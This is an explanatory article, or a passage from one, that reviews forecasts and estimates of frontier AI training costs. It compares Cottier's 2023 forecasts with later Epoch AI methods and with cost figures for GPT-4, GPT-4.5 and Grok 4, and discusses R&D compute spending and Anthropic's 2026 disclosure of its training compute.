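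Cottier and Cotra differed more about the near future. Cotra expected very fast growth until 2025 and a slowdown afterwards. Cottier's estimate for 2025 was $60 million, less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion, and with the large-scale growth rate he got only about $10 million. He suggested that the slowdown might already have begun, but his evidence was the large-scale trend, so the problems with that trend apply here too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend.

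In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) used a much steeper trend from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew by about 1.1 OOM per year. They extended this trend to the end of 2021 and, using Google Cloud's prices, estimated that a training run would cost over $450 million. If the trend continued, costs would in May 2023 pass the $13.25 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 exceed US GDP.

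Cheaper computation hardly delays this, because growth of 1.1 OOM per year is so fast. The trend reaches US GDP in November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubles every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubles every two years.

Lohn and Musser presented this result as a reason to think that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, not as a prediction that anyone would spend this much. One sign that it had already broken was that GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for the largest model at its release date.

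Cottier thought Lohn and Musser's figure of $450 million was far too high for 2021, and was 70% confident that the most expensive run of that year had cost less than $45 million. They told him by email that they meant the figure to show that the growth was unsustainable, not to estimate the highest actual cost. Their conclusion doesn't depend much on the starting point, because at their growth rate a tenfold error changes the date when costs reach the spending limit by only about a year.

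The important disagreement is about the growth rate. At Cottier's 0.49 OOM per year, costs take about twice as long to grow by any given factor as they would under the other estimate. He agreed that spending couldn't keep growing like this for decades, but pointed out that whether it levels off in 2027 or in the 2040s makes a great difference to AI timelines and governance.

### How Cottier wanted readers to take the forecasts

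On 9 February 2023, nine days after publication, Cottier announced that he had removed the extrapolations from the plots of the growth trends to avoid implying that they were reliable predictions. He had also rewritten the forecast in the summary. It had given only his best guess about future growth rates, and now gave the year in which spending would reach the threshold under different assumptions. Two plots in the section on the spending limit still extend the costs to $233 billion, with the assumptions stated beneath them.

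Cottier gave a similar warning on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he had posted the summary. A reader had written that, if the report was right, big models would cost more than $100 million to train by 2030, and universities, start-ups and open-source groups would be unable to keep up with the largest technology companies. Cottier replied that people shouldn't take the extrapolations too seriously. He explained that the shaded band around a trend line showed only the uncertainty in the regression, not his own uncertainty about the future.

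Cottier agreed that by 2030 the most advanced models would probably be out of reach for everyone except states, big technology companies and heavily funded laboratories such as OpenAI. But he thought it plausible that even the biggest developers would be unwilling to spend $100 million on the compute for a final training run by then, because efficiency might improve faster than expected or the gains might not justify the spending. This is hard to reconcile with his all-things-considered forecast, in which the most expensive run would already cost $380 million in 2025. Even the lowest starting cost and growth rate in that forecast, $55 million and 0.1 orders of magnitude per year, lead to about $170 million by 2030.

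Cottier also expected that if smaller groups fell behind, they would not be the first to reach the most important new capabilities. But the cost of training a system of a given ability falls over time, so they could still later build systems that only the richest developers could afford at first.

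## How later estimates changed the method and tested the forecasts

Epoch AI now refers readers of the 2023 report's web page to the 2024 paper *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. In it, Cottier and colleagues still counted a share of the hardware's price as the cost of a training run, but they changed almost every input to the calculation.

The later estimates started from chip-hours. Where developers had published these, the researchers no longer had to assume a utilisation rate. Otherwise, they calculated chip-hours from training compute, as before. They also included more of the equipment, multiplying the price of a GPU by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by another 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Then they added the cost of electricity.

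Google's TPUs have no purchase price, so they made a low and a high estimate of the price per chip. For the low estimate, they scaled the manufacturing cost of NVIDIA's H100 to the TPU's performance. For the high one, they used the price of a GPU about as fast as the TPU. The estimates for the TPU v4 were about $2,200 and $12,100, and they used the geometric mean, about $5,200. The result is rough, but it let them include Google's largest models, which Method 2 had left out.

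The biggest conceptual change was in how they spread the price over time. The 2023 report gave every chip a working life of two years. The 2024 paper instead assumes that hardware loses value at 0.14 OOM per year, or 28%, because newer chips offer more performance for the same money. The cost of a training run is the value that its hardware loses in the meantime:

> hardware cost ≈ value per chip when training starts × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

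A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The 0.32 is slightly higher than 28% because the formula ignores the fall in value during the run. This omission makes little difference for runs of a few months.

### Twice the hardware at nearly the same cost

Chips turned out to make up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server made up 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. So the other hardware cost slightly more than the chips, far above Cottier's 2023 guess of 20% of the chips' price. His allowance for electricity, also 20% of the chips' price, was about right.

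This might be expected to double the estimates, but the slower loss of value offsets most of it. Take a chip that costs $10,000 and that a developer starts using for training a year after it becomes available:

| | 2023 report | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Price with its share of servers and network | not counted | $20,200 |
| Value when training starts | $10,000 | $14,600 |
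| Share charged per year of use | 50% | 32% |
| Cost per year of use | $5,000 | $4,700 |

The 2024 method gives $6,500 per year if training starts as soon as the chip is available, and $3,400 if it starts two years later. The old and new methods therefore differ by about a third in either direction, depending on the age of the chips. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, and it explains why the two methods give similar costs for BLOOM.

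The choice of depreciation rate also has only a modest effect on the estimates, because faster depreciation leaves the hardware worth less when training starts but uses up more of that value during the run. When Cottier and colleagues varied the rate, their cost estimates fell by an average of 15% at 0.10 orders of magnitude per year and rose by an average of 10% at 0.18, with no significant change in the growth rate of costs.

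Comparisons with reported costs don't show whether purchase prices or rental prices give better estimates. Rental prices gave an estimate of $1.5 million for OPT-175B, much closer to the reported cost than the purchase-price estimate. They gave about $2 million for BLOOM, but the purchase-price estimate was closer.

### Results for frontier models

Cottier and colleagues found 276 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023 with usable compute estimates, of which 41 were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. The cost of training these 41 frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 per year (90% CI: 2.0 to 2.9), or 0.38 orders of magnitude per year. This is very close to the 0.39 that Cottier obtained in 2023 by mixing his two growth rates, before he lowered it by judgement.

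The most expensive runs were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million.

They also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that experiments, failed runs and fine-tuning brought the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. To estimate staff costs, they multiplied the number of contributors named in each paper by a guess at how much of their time the project took and by typical pay, about $330,000 a year including equity.

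On these assumptions, research and engineering staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the development cost, hardware for 47 to 64% and energy for 2 to 6%. Excluding equity, staff accounted for 19 to 33%. These estimates are much less certain than the chip costs, because the assumed workload for most of the models ranged from 5 to 80% of a full-time job per contributor. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, and Cottier and colleagues thought that percentage was unusually high.

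### Several prices for GPT-4

Published cost figures for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 20, mostly because they cover different things. The lower figure, $40 million, covers energy and the value that the hardware lost during the final training run. The higher figure, about $800 million, is what the hardware cost to buy, so the run used up roughly 5% of the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues recommended the lower figure for studying the economics of training and the higher one for judging how much capital a newcomer would need.

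Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "more than $100 million", as quoted by AlgeriaTech. That fits the cost of developing the model. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, and if hardware was 47 to 64% of the total, the total was about $140 million to $190 million. But Altman's figure is also not far above the cost of the final run alone at rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high on average. Yafah Edelman's report gives half a billion dollars, which is much closer to the price of the cluster than to one run's share of it.

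### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

The evidence about the cluster used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was better than the evidence about its training compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion.

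The highest estimate so far for a single training run is $490 million, for xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025. Epoch AI calculated it in two ways. The first multiplies 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20. The second adds the depreciation of purchased GPUs to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both give $490 million, so the usual gap between rental and purchase prices doesn't appear here.

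The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours. Epoch AI derived that number largely from xAI's public statements, which it described as often vague. The number is also somewhat at odds with Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips would have needed a utilisation rate of 57% to do that much work in 246 million hours. At the 35% that Cottier assumed in 2023, the same compute would take about 400 million hours and cost $800 million. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, which would reduce the discrepancy.

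### The final run as a share of spending

Even $490 million is a small part of what a leading developer spends on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the final runs of three companies with everything they spent on compute for research and development (R&D). To convert training compute into dollars, they used nearly the same formula as the 2023 report, with a rental price in place of the purchase price and replacement time:

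> cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation rate × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their IPO filings. OpenAI's come from press reports and partly rest on projections. MiniMax's share is uncertain because much of it comes from an estimate of $5 million to $51 million for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%.

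These shares imply that R&D compute cost between 4 and 10 times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a factor of 1.2 to 4 for developing one model. The two ranges aren't quite comparable, since R&D spending also includes basic research and models that a company never releases. But a final run still costs far less than staying at the frontier.

This is partly because developers test their ideas on smaller runs before committing to a large one. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it makes "the large compute spend".

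Newer training methods also make the conversion from FLOP to dollars less reliable. Developers now follow the main training run with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing these attempts leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so Denain and Wu assumed a lower utilisation rate for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training. Their rate for ordinary training is 15 to 35%. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20% and their appendix gives 1 to 10%. Using a single rate for all systems, such as Cottier's 35%, would underestimate the cost of models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

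Total spending has grown faster than the cost of individual runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) calculated that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew by 3 times per year. These totals include the cost of serving customers and partly reflect higher prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was buying compute on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

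### What Anthropic disclosed about its training compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates for these models had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the 10²⁶ FLOP figure covers reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

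Any cost calculated from such an estimate is too high by the same factor. 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $260 million with values in the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges for ordinary training, and about $100 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore probably cost less than $260 million each, and some much less. This fits a note that Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025, according to which Anthropic put the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at "a few tens of millions of dollars" and expected future models to be much bigger.

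The correction in dollars can differ from the correction in FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, several of which he now thinks are below the limit. He had also assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which needs less hardware per operation, and now thinks 16-bit is more likely, so his estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

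Overestimates of this kind could also inflate estimated growth rates. Developers published much more about their training in 2020 than they do now, so if outsiders' guesses for recent models are too high, a trend line through old and new models will be too steep. The disclosure doesn't show how large this effect is. It covers most of one company's models, possibly excluding the largest, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), so there is no reason to reduce the estimates for Grok 4 or GPT-4.5 by the same factor. The estimate for GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on its training compute.

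### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

The 2023 report gives several forecasts of the cost of the most expensive training run at about the start of 2025. Grok 4 came out half a year later, but it is the closest thing to a test of those forecasts.

| Forecast | Cost | Grok 4's $490 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier, trend for large-scale systems | $10 million | 49 |
| Cottier, trend for all systems | $60 million | 8 |
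| Cottier, independent impression | $200 million | 2.5 |
| Cottier, all-things-considered view | $380 million | 1.3 |
| Cotra | $1 billion | 0.5 |

Cottier's all-things-considered forecast was very close, and even closer after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and mid-2025, so Grok 4 cost about $390 million in the 2020 dollars he used. GPT-4.5, which is nearer to the forecast date, cost somewhat less. The differences in method are too small to change the ranking, since the old and new methods of calculating hardware costs give similar results.

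Both extrapolations from the data failed, mainly because they started too low. According to Cottier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the same month that Cottier took his copy of the database. Training GPT-4 cost 12 times as much as training Minerva, the most expensive system in that copy, but OpenAI didn't announce the model until March 2023.

If Cottier had been able to start from GPT-4's $40 million, his growth rate of 0.49 OOM per year would have given about $580 million for the start of 2025, and the mixed rate of 0.39 about $340 million. His growth rates for the near future were therefore reasonable. His intuitive increase to the starting cost made up for most of the missing data, but he then reduced the growth rate too far. The highest training cost grew by about 2.9 times per year from GPT-4's release to Grok 4's, compared with 1.6 times in his all-things-considered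 view.

Lohn and Musser's estimate of $450 million for the end of 2021 was about three years early, which supports Cottier's view that it was much too high for that date.

### The billion-dollar run and the $233 billion limit

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4 and assumed that costs would grow 2.4 times per year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in April 2024 that someone would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

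For a while, costs exceeded the projection. The trend gives about $310 million for mid-2025 and does not reach $490 million, Grok 4's estimated cost, until early 2026. But no publicly known run had reached $1 billion by early December 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4.

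With less than a month left, the projection looks slightly too early, though Grok 4's chip-hours are uncertain enough that it could have cost close to $1 billion. There could also have been a more expensive run whose size outsiders don't know. Anthropic has delayed a large run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that run would cost about $1.5 billion and miss the projected date by only a few months.

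It is too early to score the forecasts of when a training run will cost $233 billion, but they can be updated. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, the cost would reach that amount in 2032 if it grows by 0.38 OOM per year, and in about 2039 if it grows by 0.2 OOM per year. Cottier's original dates were 2032, from the trend for all systems, and 2040, in his all-things-considered view. The first date hasn't changed because the higher starting cost and the slower growth rate cancel out.
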